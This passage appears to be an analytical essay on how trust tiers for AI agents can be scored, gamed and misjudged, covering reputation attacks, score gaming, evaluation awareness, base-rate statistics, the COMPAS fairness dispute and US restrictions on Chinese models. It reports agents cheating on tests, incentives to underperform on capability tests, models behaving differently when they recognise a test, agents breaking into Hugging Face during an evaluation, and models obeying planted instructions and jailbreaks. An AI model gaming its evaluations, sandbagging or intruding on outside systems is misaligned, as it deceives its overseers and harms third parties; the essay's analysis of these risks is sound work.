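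Agents that deal with strangers are harder to recognise. Hood's Tier 1 checks can make an identity harder to fake, but they don't show that it is the agent's first. Hood's identity document has a field for the owner. A trust provider could use this field to carry a bad record over to the owner's next agent, but Hood leaves the scoring method to the provider.

A single party can also hold many identities and have them vouch for one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that researchers studying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't fraud, but a reputation system that counted their endorsements as independent would be badly wrong.

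As their main remedy, Reid and colleagues propose binding every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that a hundred endorsements from one principal count as one. A workable reputation system also has to correct for language models' tendency to overweight praise when summarising reports about an agent. Reid and colleagues found no system in use in August 2026 that did both, and argued that building one would need agreement between platforms.

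Another remedy is to make a new identity of little use. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that substantial cooperation can survive on the internet if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established participants. AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance already apply a similar rule by starting agents in the lowest tier. For example, if a critical incident restarts a Senior agent's eight-week wait for promotion under the Alliance's framework, the agent needs eight clean weeks to reach the next tier under its old name, but at least fourteen under a new one.

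This rule burdens honest newcomers. A sound refund agent with no history is treated the same as a bad one that has changed its name, and its supplier must put it through weeks of supervised work before anyone relies on it. Binding agents to verified principals would reduce that burden, because a supplier with a good record could vouch for a new agent and would have something to lose if the agent behaved badly.

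### Recovering by waiting and choosing easy work

Sato's draft also lets a bad score rise towards 0.5 while the agent does nothing, even though the draft bans raising scores without new evidence. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.35 after one half-life and 0.425 after two. A programmer can't satisfy both rules, so two versions of the software could treat the same idle agent differently.

There is a case for letting low scores recover, since evidence of bad conduct goes out of date just as evidence of good conduct does. An idle agent's score also can't rise above 0.5, so the agent can't gain promotion by waiting if the operator sets the pass marks higher than that. The danger is that a low score can recover before anyone acts on a recommendation to reduce the agent's authority. If the operator's threshold for reducing authority is 0.4, a judgement score of 0.2 rises back above it after about 71 idle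 days, and the current score then no longer supports the recommendation.

Sato's summary for reviewers can show that idleness has lowered an agent's self-assessment score, but it has no field to show that idleness has raised one. A safer rule would leave a low score unchanged and report its age, so the reviewer could see that the agent had behaved badly and that the evidence was old.

Any new signal resets the timer for a high score's decay, so an agent that once did difficult work well could keep most of its score by doing one easy job a week.

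Completion scores reward easy work more directly. Suppose the refund agent settles 95 per cent of simple claims and 60 per cent of disputed ones. With equal numbers of each, its completion score is 77.5 per cent. If its operator sends it nine simple claims for every disputed one, the score rises to 91.5 per cent, although the agent is no better at settling either kind.

Sato's defence is to give extra weight to sessions with at least ten steps. But length is a poor proxy for difficulty, and the rule would favour an agent that took ten steps on a simple claim over one that settled a hard dispute in six. Sato also recommends that implementations keep separate records for types of work that demand different behaviour. This would work better, because a shop could compare agents on disputes alone. The shop could also assign cases at random, so that neither the agent nor its supplier chose the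 mix.

The draft considers two further ways to game its scores. In one, an agent might declare low confidence whenever it expects the software to deny an action. Sato replies that this brings no benefit because a low-confidence denial counts as neutral, but the agent does benefit by avoiding the strongly negative mark for a high-confidence denial. That benefit may be harmless, since the score is meant to encourage agents to admit doubt when they expect a denial. Elsewhere the draft describes a low-confidence denial as a positive sign of calibration, and software that rewarded such denials would give agents a reason to propose actions they expected to be denied.

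An agent might also ask people for help with trivial matters to look prudent. Sato's small penalty for quick approvals is meant to prevent this, but approval time depends as much on the employee's speed as on how trivial the question is. On a busy day, when nobody opens the request for a minute, the same trivial question improves the agent's score.

All these defences rely on a signed log that the agent can't alter. This is better than letting agents report their own performance because an agent can't invent a good record, but anyone can still try to influence which events occur. Requiring a person to approve each promotion helps only if that person examines the cases behind the scores.

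### Models that respond to being tested

Training optimises a model against a measure, so the model may come to respond to tests without anyone intending it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run. This result doesn't establish a rate for released models.

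Later evidence is consistent with this. Bengio and colleagues say that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In OpenAI's simulated-deployment study, one model identified nearly all traditional tests, but that result isn't comparable with the 20.6 per cent, because identifying a test when asked is different from raising the possibility unprompted.

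A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. To find out, a tester has to compare its behaviour in cases that are as alike as possible except in how much they look like tests. If the refund agent refuses a doubtful claim in an obvious test but pays the same claim in a realistic simulation, the shop should base the tier on the simulation.

The incentive also depends on what the grade measures. A high score on a reliability test brings an agent more freedom, but a high score on a test of dangerous capability brings its developer more restrictions, so deliberately underperforming on the second test would be advantageous. Reid and colleagues point out that a single success shows that an agent has a capability, whereas showing that it lacks one would take exhaustive testing of a system that may be hiding it.

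A result is therefore more credible when it goes against the interests of whoever produced it. If a model does well on a test of hacking, its developer can be confident that it can hack, but a poor result is weaker evidence that it can't. On a test of honesty, a failure is more informative than a pass.

Cheating causes a different problem, because testers have to decide how to score a dishonest success. In June 2026, the AI evaluation group METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figures depended on how METR scored the model's cheating, and METR did not consider them robust.

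Suppose the refund agent decides 60 of 100 test requests correctly without cheating, gets 20 right by exploiting a flaw in the test and gets 20 wrong. Its score is 80 per cent if cheating counts as success and 60 per cent if it counts as failure. If the shop drops the 20 cases where the agent cheated, the score is 75 per cent, but this assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. For a trust tier, the shop should count these cases as failures, because it needs to know how often it can rely on the agent's work. It should also record the cheating separately, since an agent that exploits a test may exploit the refund system too.

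The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during a test of OpenAI's agents, showed that pursuing a score can cause harm outside the test. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this motive from what the agents wrote and did, and stated it with caution.

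The incident shows that the agents were capable of a serious attack, which should affect the grade for hazard, and that they would go far outside their task for information about a score, which should affect the grade for trustworthiness. An operator who recorded only the final test result could miss the evidence about trustworthiness. The shop should therefore keep the software that scores its refund agent out of the agent's reach, and lower the agent's tier for any attempt to interfere with that software, even if the agent's refund decisions are all correct.

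## How often a grading scheme errs

A grading scheme makes mistakes even if suppliers don't coach their agents for the test and the agents don't recognise it as a test. The number of mistakes depends as much on which agents are on the market as on the test's accuracy.

### Why most flagged agents can be safe

Suppose there are 10,000 refund agents on the market and 1 per cent of them are unsafe. A test catches 90 per cent of the unsafe agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones.

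| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged agents, only 90 (15 per cent) are unsafe. Safe agents outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces most of the flags. The test is still informative, because a flag raises an agent's chance of being unsafe from 1 to 15 per cent and a pass lowers it to about 0.1 per cent.

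A developer could easily miss this problem if it validated the test on equal numbers of safe and unsafe agents. About 95 per cent of the flags would then be correct, because the base rate would be 50 times higher than on the market.

A second test can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the 585 flagged agents took another test of the same accuracy, 81 unsafe and about 25 safe agents would still be flagged, so roughly three-quarters of the flags would be right. But the second test would also clear nine more unsafe agents. Repeating the first test would help much less, since it would tend to flag the same safe agents again.

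The 495 false alarms burden suppliers and the shops that check sound work. The ten unsafe agents that pass can harm people who had no part in the grading, such as a customer whose card details an agent reveals.

### Setting the cut-off by cost

If an operator can estimate an agent's chance p of being unsafe, it minimises the expected cost by restricting the agent whenever

p > D ÷ (T + D)

T is the harm from trusting an unsafe agent, and D is the harm from distrusting a safe one. If T is 20 times D, the operator should restrict any agent with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe.

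In the example, the operator should restrict the flagged agents and trust those that passed if T is between 5.5 and about 940 times D. Below that range the operator should trust every agent, and above it restrict every agent, whatever the test result.

The operator can often also choose how bad a score must be before the test flags an agent. Suppose it costs $1,000 to wrongly distrust an agent, and the same test could have any of three cut-offs:

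| Cut-off | Unsafe agents passed | Safe agents flagged | Total cost if T is $5,000 | If T is $50,000 | If T is $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 99 | $0.3m | $2.1m | $20.1m |
| Middle | 10 | 495 | $0.5m | $1.0m | $5.5m |
| Strict | 2 | 1,980 | $2.0m | $2.1m | $3.0m |

Each cut-off does the least harm in one of the three cases, so we can't choose the best one without first deciding how harmful each kind of error is.

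The relative harm of the two kinds of error is often uncertain. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from criminal justice that failing to identify a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. By the formula above, a ratio of 2.6 puts the cut-off at a 28 per cent chance of reoffending, and a ratio of 15 at about 6 per cent.

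Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that a fair procedure sets its threshold by giving proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to a wrong decision. If a shop counted only its own losses, ignoring the supplier's lost sales would push it to restrict too many agents, while ignoring harm to its customers would push it to restrict too few.

### What a clean record proves

Schemes also promote agents for working without a fault. If an agent fails on each trial with probability f, independently of the other trials, then

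chance of n trials without a failure = (1 − f)^n

Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

highest compatible f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance that an agent failing 2% of the time has this record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
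| 3,000 | 0.1% | Effectively zero |

An agent can complete Sato's minimum of 20 sessions or AWS's window of 50 actions without a failure and still have a failure rate that most organizations would find unacceptable. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Drug researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the usual shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, so the exact formula is better for 20 sessions. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends instead a formula that also works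 for confidence levels other than 95 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, 50 actions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8 per cent.

The agent's true failure rate may be far below these limits, and an operator can combine the agent's record with what it knows about the market. For example, if one agent in ten fails on 2 per cent of its actions and the rest never fail, 50 clean actions reduce the chance that an agent is faulty from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

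A clean run is weaker evidence of reliability when an agent has had repeated chances to produce one. If a scheme promotes an agent as soon as it has completed 50 clean actions in a row, an agent that fails 2 per cent of the time will qualify after 87 actions on average. The operator should therefore look at the whole record, including the failures before the clean run.

A record can also be clean because nobody noticed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If a shop detects only half of its agent's wrong refunds, 50 actions with no detected errors are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11.6 per cent.

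### Rare and severe failures

The more a failure costs, the less often an operator can tolerate it and the longer the clean record it needs. By the rule of three,

clean trials needed ≈ 3 × cost of one failure ÷ expected loss the operator will accept per trial

If each mistake costs $40, a shop that accepts an expected loss of 10 cents per refund needs about 1,200 trials without a mistake to rule out a higher expected loss. If the agent could instead leak the customer database, at a cost of $100,000, the shop would need three million.

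The Cloud Security Alliance requires eight weeks without a critical incident for its top grade. At 100 refunds a day, a system would handle 5,600 refunds in that time, and a clean record over that many limits the rate of critical incidents to about 1 in 1,900. If each incident cost $100,000, the expected loss could still be more than $50 a refund.

Severe failures may also need a trigger, such as a customer who hides instructions in a complaint. If no customer tried this during the eight weeks, the record contains no evidence of how the agent would respond, no matter how many refunds it handled.

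### When the trials are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each trial's result is independent of the others. This assumption fails for AI agents because many copies can share the same model, instructions and tools, so a message that tricks one copy is likely to trick the others.

Suppose 100 shops use the same refund agent, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one shop a day has a failure, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If the copies always fail together, no shop has a failure on about 99 days out of 100, and all 100 shops have one on the remaining day. The average number of failures is the same, but an insurer or payment company that serves all the shops faces a much greater danger.

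Copies can also make a record look longer than it is. After 50 days without a failure, the supplier could advertise 5,000 clean days across its customers, which would seem to limit the failure rate to 0.06 per cent a day. But if the copies always fail together, there have been only 50 independent trials, and the limit is 5.8 per cent. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent a day would get through those 50 days without a failure 61 per cent of the time.

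Real copies probably fall between these extremes, because shops send them different requests and give them different permissions. So many agents joined the Hugging Face break-in that they probably didn't decide independently. But agents that work together can influence one another, so the incident is weak evidence about copies in separate shops.

The same problem affects the count of 585 flagged agents. If the 10,000 agents were 100 products with 100 identical copies each, all the unsafe agents could be copies of a single product. The test would then catch all 100 or miss all 100, even though it would miss ten on average.

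After an update, an agent's record may describe a version that is no longer running. AWS warns that a change to the prompt or model can make an accurate agent start making things up from one day to the next. If the operator doesn't clear the 50-action window, then after the new version's first ten actions, the other 40 in the window still come from the old version. Clearing the window discards useful evidence if the update changed little. The operator could instead keep the old record and require approval for high-risk actions until the new version has its own record.

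An agent's record is similarly limited as evidence about new tasks. Sato's draft says that a high score isn't unconditional evidence of trustworthiness for tasks the agent has not recently performed. If only five of an agent's 50 clean actions were refunds of more than $1,000, its failure rate on refunds that large could be as high as 45 per cent at the same level of confidence. This is another reason to keep separate records for different kinds of work.

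### The dispute over COMPAS

When groups have different base rates, a scheme can look fair or unfair depending on how one counts its errors. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another offence. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrests, treating scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". The percentages below come from its counts.

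| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, as a share of those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk label, as a share of those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| No new arrest, as a share of those labelled higher-risk | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |
| New arrest, as a share of those labelled low-risk | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

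ProPublica called the program biased because, among defendants who had no new arrest, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. Northpointe replied that the label meant much the same for both groups, since 63 per cent of the black defendants who had it and 59 per cent of the white ones were arrested again. Both calculations include the 805 black defendants who had the label but no new arrest. ProPublica counted them as a share of all black defendants with no new arrest, while in Northpointe's figures they are the other 37 per cent of black defendants with the label.

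Error rates with different denominators are easy to confuse. ProPublica's journalists wrote in their published reply to Northpointe that 45 per cent of higher-risk black defendants "were misclassified". The correct figure for that group is 37 per cent. The 45 per cent figure is the share of black defendants with no new arrest who had been labelled higher-risk.

The data also contained an error that both sides overlooked. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders followed for less than two years, while dropping non-reoffenders with equally short records. Correcting this lowers the base rate of new arrests from 51 to 43 per cent for black defendants and from 39 to 30 per cent for white defendants. The higher-risk label is then correct for 55 per cent of the black defendants who received it and 49 per cent of the white defendants,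 so it was less reliable than either side had thought. The gap ProPublica reported, 45 per cent against 23, doesn't change.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by an identity. In terms of agents, let p be the base rate of unsafe ones. The miss rate is the share of unsafe agents that pass, the false alarm rate is the share of safe agents that the test flags, and the predictive value is the share of flagged agents that are unsafe. Out of N agents, the test flags

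unsafe agents: N × p × (1 − miss rate)

safe agents: N × (1 − p) × false alarm rate

By the definition of predictive value, the number of safe agents flagged divided by the number of unsafe agents flagged must equal (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value. Substituting the two expressions and rearranging gives

false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × (1 − miss rate)

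If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and miss rate, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the test makes no false alarms. In ProPublica's data, the false alarm rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. That ratio is the product of three factors. The odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high for black defendants. The program also caught a larger share of black reoffenders, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and the label's predictive value was slightly higher for black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85.

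An operator might hope to escape the conflict by using scores without a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work either. They set three conditions for a score that states a probability:

1. Of the agents in each group that receive a given score, that proportion really are unsafe (calibration).
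2. Unsafe agents have the same average score in both groups.
3. Safe agents have the same average score in both groups.

Let x be the average score of unsafe agents and y that of safe ones. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If the two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x is 1 and y is 0, so the score must predict perfectly. If the base rates are equal, giving every agent the same score meets all three conditions but is useless for sorting. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to human judges, because it doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

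### What unequal false alarms show

The theorems don't settle which measure of fairness matters. Long argues that unequal false alarm rates are not in themselves unfair. In Long's example, the organisers of a caving trip exclude people over six feet tall, judging height by length of stride. A given stride predicts height equally well for men and women, but because more men are tall, the organisers wrongly exclude a larger share of the men who aren't over six feet. To equalise the rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

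*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that differences in error rates often reflect the distribution of risk in each group more than the quality of the decisions. This is a good reason not to treat the gap ProPublica reported as proof that the formula is biased.

The gap still has consequences for the people it affects. If a higher-risk label brings a harsher penalty, Chouldechova shows that among people who don't reoffend,

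difference in average penalty = extra penalty × difference in false alarm rates

If the label added ten days in jail, black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two more days on average than white defendants with no new arrest. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. A calibrated score can therefore be a judge's best available guide and still place a heavier burden on the innocent members of one group.

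### Two model families

Suppose refund agents come from two model families, with 10,000 agents in each. In family A, 1 per cent of agents are unsafe, compared with 10 per cent in family B. A grader tunes its test so that, in both families, it misses 20 per cent of the unsafe agents and half of the agents it flags are unsafe.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents | 100 | 1,000 |
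| Unsafe agents flagged | 80 | 800 |
| Safe agents flagged | 80 of 9,900 (0.8%) | 800 of 9,000 (8.9%) |

A safe agent in family B is 11 times as likely to be flagged as one in family A, although a flagged agent is equally likely to be unsafe in either family. If the grader lowered B's false alarm rate to 0.8 per cent while keeping the same predictive value, it would catch only about 73 of B's 1,000 unsafe agents.

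The grader could instead give the two families equal error rates. Suppose it used the test from the start of this section, which catches 90 per cent of unsafe agents and flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Of the agents it flagged, 15 per cent would be unsafe in family A and 67 per cent in family B. An operator that gave every flagged agent the same restrictions would then ignore a large difference in risk.

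The base rates may be wrong. Chouldechova notes that COMPAS's accuracy is measured against arrests, and that American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes, according to the statistics then available. If operators watch family B more closely, they will record more of its failures, and it may look more dangerous than it is.

Whether or not a grader should take family into account, a better test would reduce the harm. If 90 per cent of flags were correct and the miss rate stayed at 20 per cent, the number of safe agents flagged would fall from 80 to about 9 in family A and from 800 to about 89 in family B. Safe agents in B would still be 11 times as likely to be flagged as those in A, but over 700 fewer of them would be wrongly distrusted.

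## Judging an AI system by its maker, country or model family

Whether a grader should take an agent's family into account depends mainly on how good the evidence about the agent itself is. The economist Edmund Phelps (1972) modelled the choice for employers who have an imperfect test of each applicant and know the average of the applicant's group. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain (1977) developed the model. For an AI system it gives

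estimate = (1 − r) × family average + r × individual score

Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores within a family that comes from real differences between its members. The formula is the earlier correction for luck, with the family in place of the whole market.

Suppose two systems both score 90 on a test, but one comes from a family that averages 40 and the other from a family that averages 80.

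| Family average | Individual score | Estimate if r = 0.3 | Estimate if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 55 | 85 |
| 80 | 90 | 83 | 89 |

An operator that trusts any system with an estimate of at least 80 would accept only one of the two systems on the poor test, but both on the good one. Using family averages this way is statistical discrimination. If the averages are right, it makes the operator's estimates more accurate on average, but safe members of the worse family still face more false alarms. For example, a system that deserves its 90 is marked down to 55 because of its family's average.

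More evidence about the individual should reduce the family's influence. Ten tests with a reliability of 0.3 each, and with independent errors, have a combined reliability of

10 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

If the first system still averages 90 across all ten, its estimate rises to about 81. An operator that kept treating it as a 55 would be stereotyping it by giving the new evidence too little weight. A family average can also mislead if it comes from one notorious failure, from models no longer in use or from a different trait. For example, a family's record on political questions is weak evidence of how its members handle refunds.

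Aigner and Cain also considered a test that works better for one group than another. Suppose two model families both average 60, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 for family A and only 0.5 for family B, perhaps because its designers built it around A's way of calling tools. A score of 90 gives an estimate of 87 in A and 75 in B, while a score of 30 gives 33 in A and 45 in B. The less reliable test therefore hurts B's best members and helps its worst. If employers also dislike risk, the extra uncertainty lowers pay for the whole group that is tested less reliably. An operator that loses more by trusting a bad agent than by rejecting a good one has a similar reason to mark down all of B, and a better test for B would remove that reason.

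### What the individual is

Phelps's employers at least knew what an individual was. A model has successive versions, runs as many copies at once and can sit underneath hundreds of products. The definition of reliability helps to show which of these an operator should judge separately:

r = V ÷ (V + N)

V is the variance in real quality among members of the family, and N is the variance that chance adds to their scores. Suppose chance adds a standard deviation of 4 points, so N is 16.

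If the members are identical copies with the same instructions and tools, V is zero and so is r. If one copy scores 90 when a thousand others average 85, it was lucky, and 85 is the better estimate, so it is correct to judge the copy entirely by its kind. If the members are different products with a standard deviation of 2 points between them, r is 0.2 and the family average should still count for more than a product's own results. If the standard deviation is 12 points, r is 0.9 and each product should be judged mostly on its own results.

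Shared weights justify judging products as a group when the products built on them differ little in the trait at issue. Susceptibility to planted instructions probably comes largely from the weights, so if one shop's refund agent obeys such an instruction, every shop using the same model has reason to test for it at once. The operator sets how much an agent can pay, so a failure caused by one shop's careless limit is no evidence about the others. Results from one version of a model are partial evidence about the next, and only testing shows how much the new version has changed.

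Country is a much looser grouping than shared weights, and a product's country may not even be clear. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Moonshot is one of six Chinese developers that extracted outputs from American models to train their own. Some of what Cursor's model learned may therefore have come from American models through Kimi K2.5.

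### Bans on a maker and on a country

American restrictions on Chinese AI include bans on one company and proposals to exclude a whole country. The U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) is one such proposal. According to Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025), the bill would have a federal council list AI models developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Executive agencies could not buy or use a listed model without an exemption from Congress or the White House budget office. A model could be removed from the list with proof that no foreign adversary controls it.

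The bill appears to have stalled. The wtfvote.us page *No Adversarial AI Act* shows no action after the House sent it to committee the day it was introduced, and R&D World still described it as a proposal in June 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The main ban in force concerns the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In late July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. It made the order public in October. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order doesn't apply to the Defense Department, though one of its agencies had banned DeepSeek in January 2025. Congress restricted DeepSeek in intelligence systems late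 that year, and the annual defence act further prohibited acquiring certain foreign AI, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). New York and Texas are among the states with their own restrictions.

In a November 2026 report, two House committee chairmen recommended keeping all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work, and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists these among the report's 12 recommendations.

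Under the bill, a listed model could not get off the list by behaving well, because the only test is who controls it. That would be a serious defect in a trust tier. It makes more sense in a ban meant to guard against what the controlling government could do, since good conduct today doesn't remove that power.

### What the government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests Chinese models for the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round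 the models' safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

A shop choosing a model for its refund agent should take the hijacking result seriously. The result was measured on R1-0528's own weights, so applying it to an agent that runs on that model is not stereotyping. It is weak evidence about Chinese models in general, because it comes from one company's products in one year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gave a milder verdict on a different Chinese developer's model, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

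Even verdicts on a single maker go out of date. In the 2025 tests, an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American match on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results had made it look comparable with models only two months old, which is a reason to discount a maker's claims about itself. Because the evaluation measured capability and cost, it can't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weakness to hijacking.

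CAISI made its V4 Pro figures more credible by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's scores to check its own set-up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a less credible conclusion from the 2025 tests. He said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but the only foreign models in the comparison were DeepSeek's.

Suppose an operator made the same leap and assumed from the jailbreaking figures that Chinese models refuse 6 per cent of malicious requests on average and American models 92 per cent. It then tests a new model from each country, and both refuse 80 per cent. With a reliability of 0.3, the formula rates the Chinese model at 28 and the American one at 88. With a reliability of 0.9, the ratings are 73 and 81. A tester can put hundreds of such requests to a model, so 0.9 is the more realistic reliability,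 and country should count for little after testing.

### Access to data and influence by the state

The argument about data does not depend on how a model behaves. The Homeland Security notice says that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the Chinese authorities could access the data on them, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. An official who pastes a confidential document into DeepSeek's app may expose it even if the model answers perfectly. The location of the company and its servers is therefore directly relevant to this objection, which cannot be resolved by testing the model.

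But the argument is much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Running DeepSeek's weights on a shop's own server does not send its customers' details to China. Airbnb said that the few Chinese open models it used ran only through approved American providers. The notice adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and mentions critical flaws that researchers found in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Because those flaws are in the app, they don't justify removing a product that another company has built on the weights and runs in America.

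The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, makes a separate argument that a company adopting a model also takes in the priorities of its developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". CAISI's count of Chinese Communist Party narratives supports part of this claim. That finding is important for a service that summarises the news, but it has little bearing on one that decides whether a kettle was broken.

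The committees' more worrying claim is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and replies that hard-to-detect risks are probably present in any AI system. The committees do have a coherent reason to look at the maker. If no test can detect a hidden behaviour, r is close to zero and the formula puts nearly all the weight on the group. But nobody can measure a group average for a behaviour that no test detects, so the committees are left with a judgement about a government's motives and its power over companies. An intelligence agency may reasonably act on that judgement, but a shop has less to fear and less reason to take the same precaution.

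Choosing models by country can be expensive, since American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren points to the delivery company DoorDash, which treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files for tampering and uses overlapping guardrails. These measures work against hidden faults in models from any country, though they can't guarantee that every fault will be caught.

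The committees also warn about hacking. They report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) can build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This warning concerns the model's hazard level. Barring agencies from using the model would not stop an attacker from downloading it.

Some of the evidence about Z.ai itself counts in its favour. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. This counts only modestly if users can remove those controls afterwards.

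China's commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order "discriminatory", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The charge is unpersuasive for DeepSeek's hosted service, where the concern is the location of the data, but stronger for products that share only its weights. American critics object to a general ban on other grounds. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns that it could violate the First Amendment, because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says officials may worry about harming start-ups that depend on the models. Both prefer procurement rules together with published security findings, which would at least let a buyer judge the model in question.

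### Intrusions by American models

Country of origin did not predict several breaches that came to light in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Models from Google and Meta also entered outside companies' systems during tests, according to other disclosures that year. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as Anthropic's disclosure.

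These cases don't show that American models are more dangerous than Chinese ones. American developers may run more tests of this kind or be more willing to admit what went wrong, and a developer that discloses nothing has a clean public record. The cases also don't show that a refund agent built on one of these companies' models would attack anybody, since the shop would give it a different task and far fewer tools.

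They do show that American origin is not enough to establish good conduct. An operator that rejected a Chinese model because it might exceed its instructions, but accepted an American one without asking whether it had already done so, would be judging both by stereotype. It would be using country as a proxy for conduct that someone could have examined directly, much as nationality has been used to score people for welfare fraud.

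### How a low grade keeps itself in place

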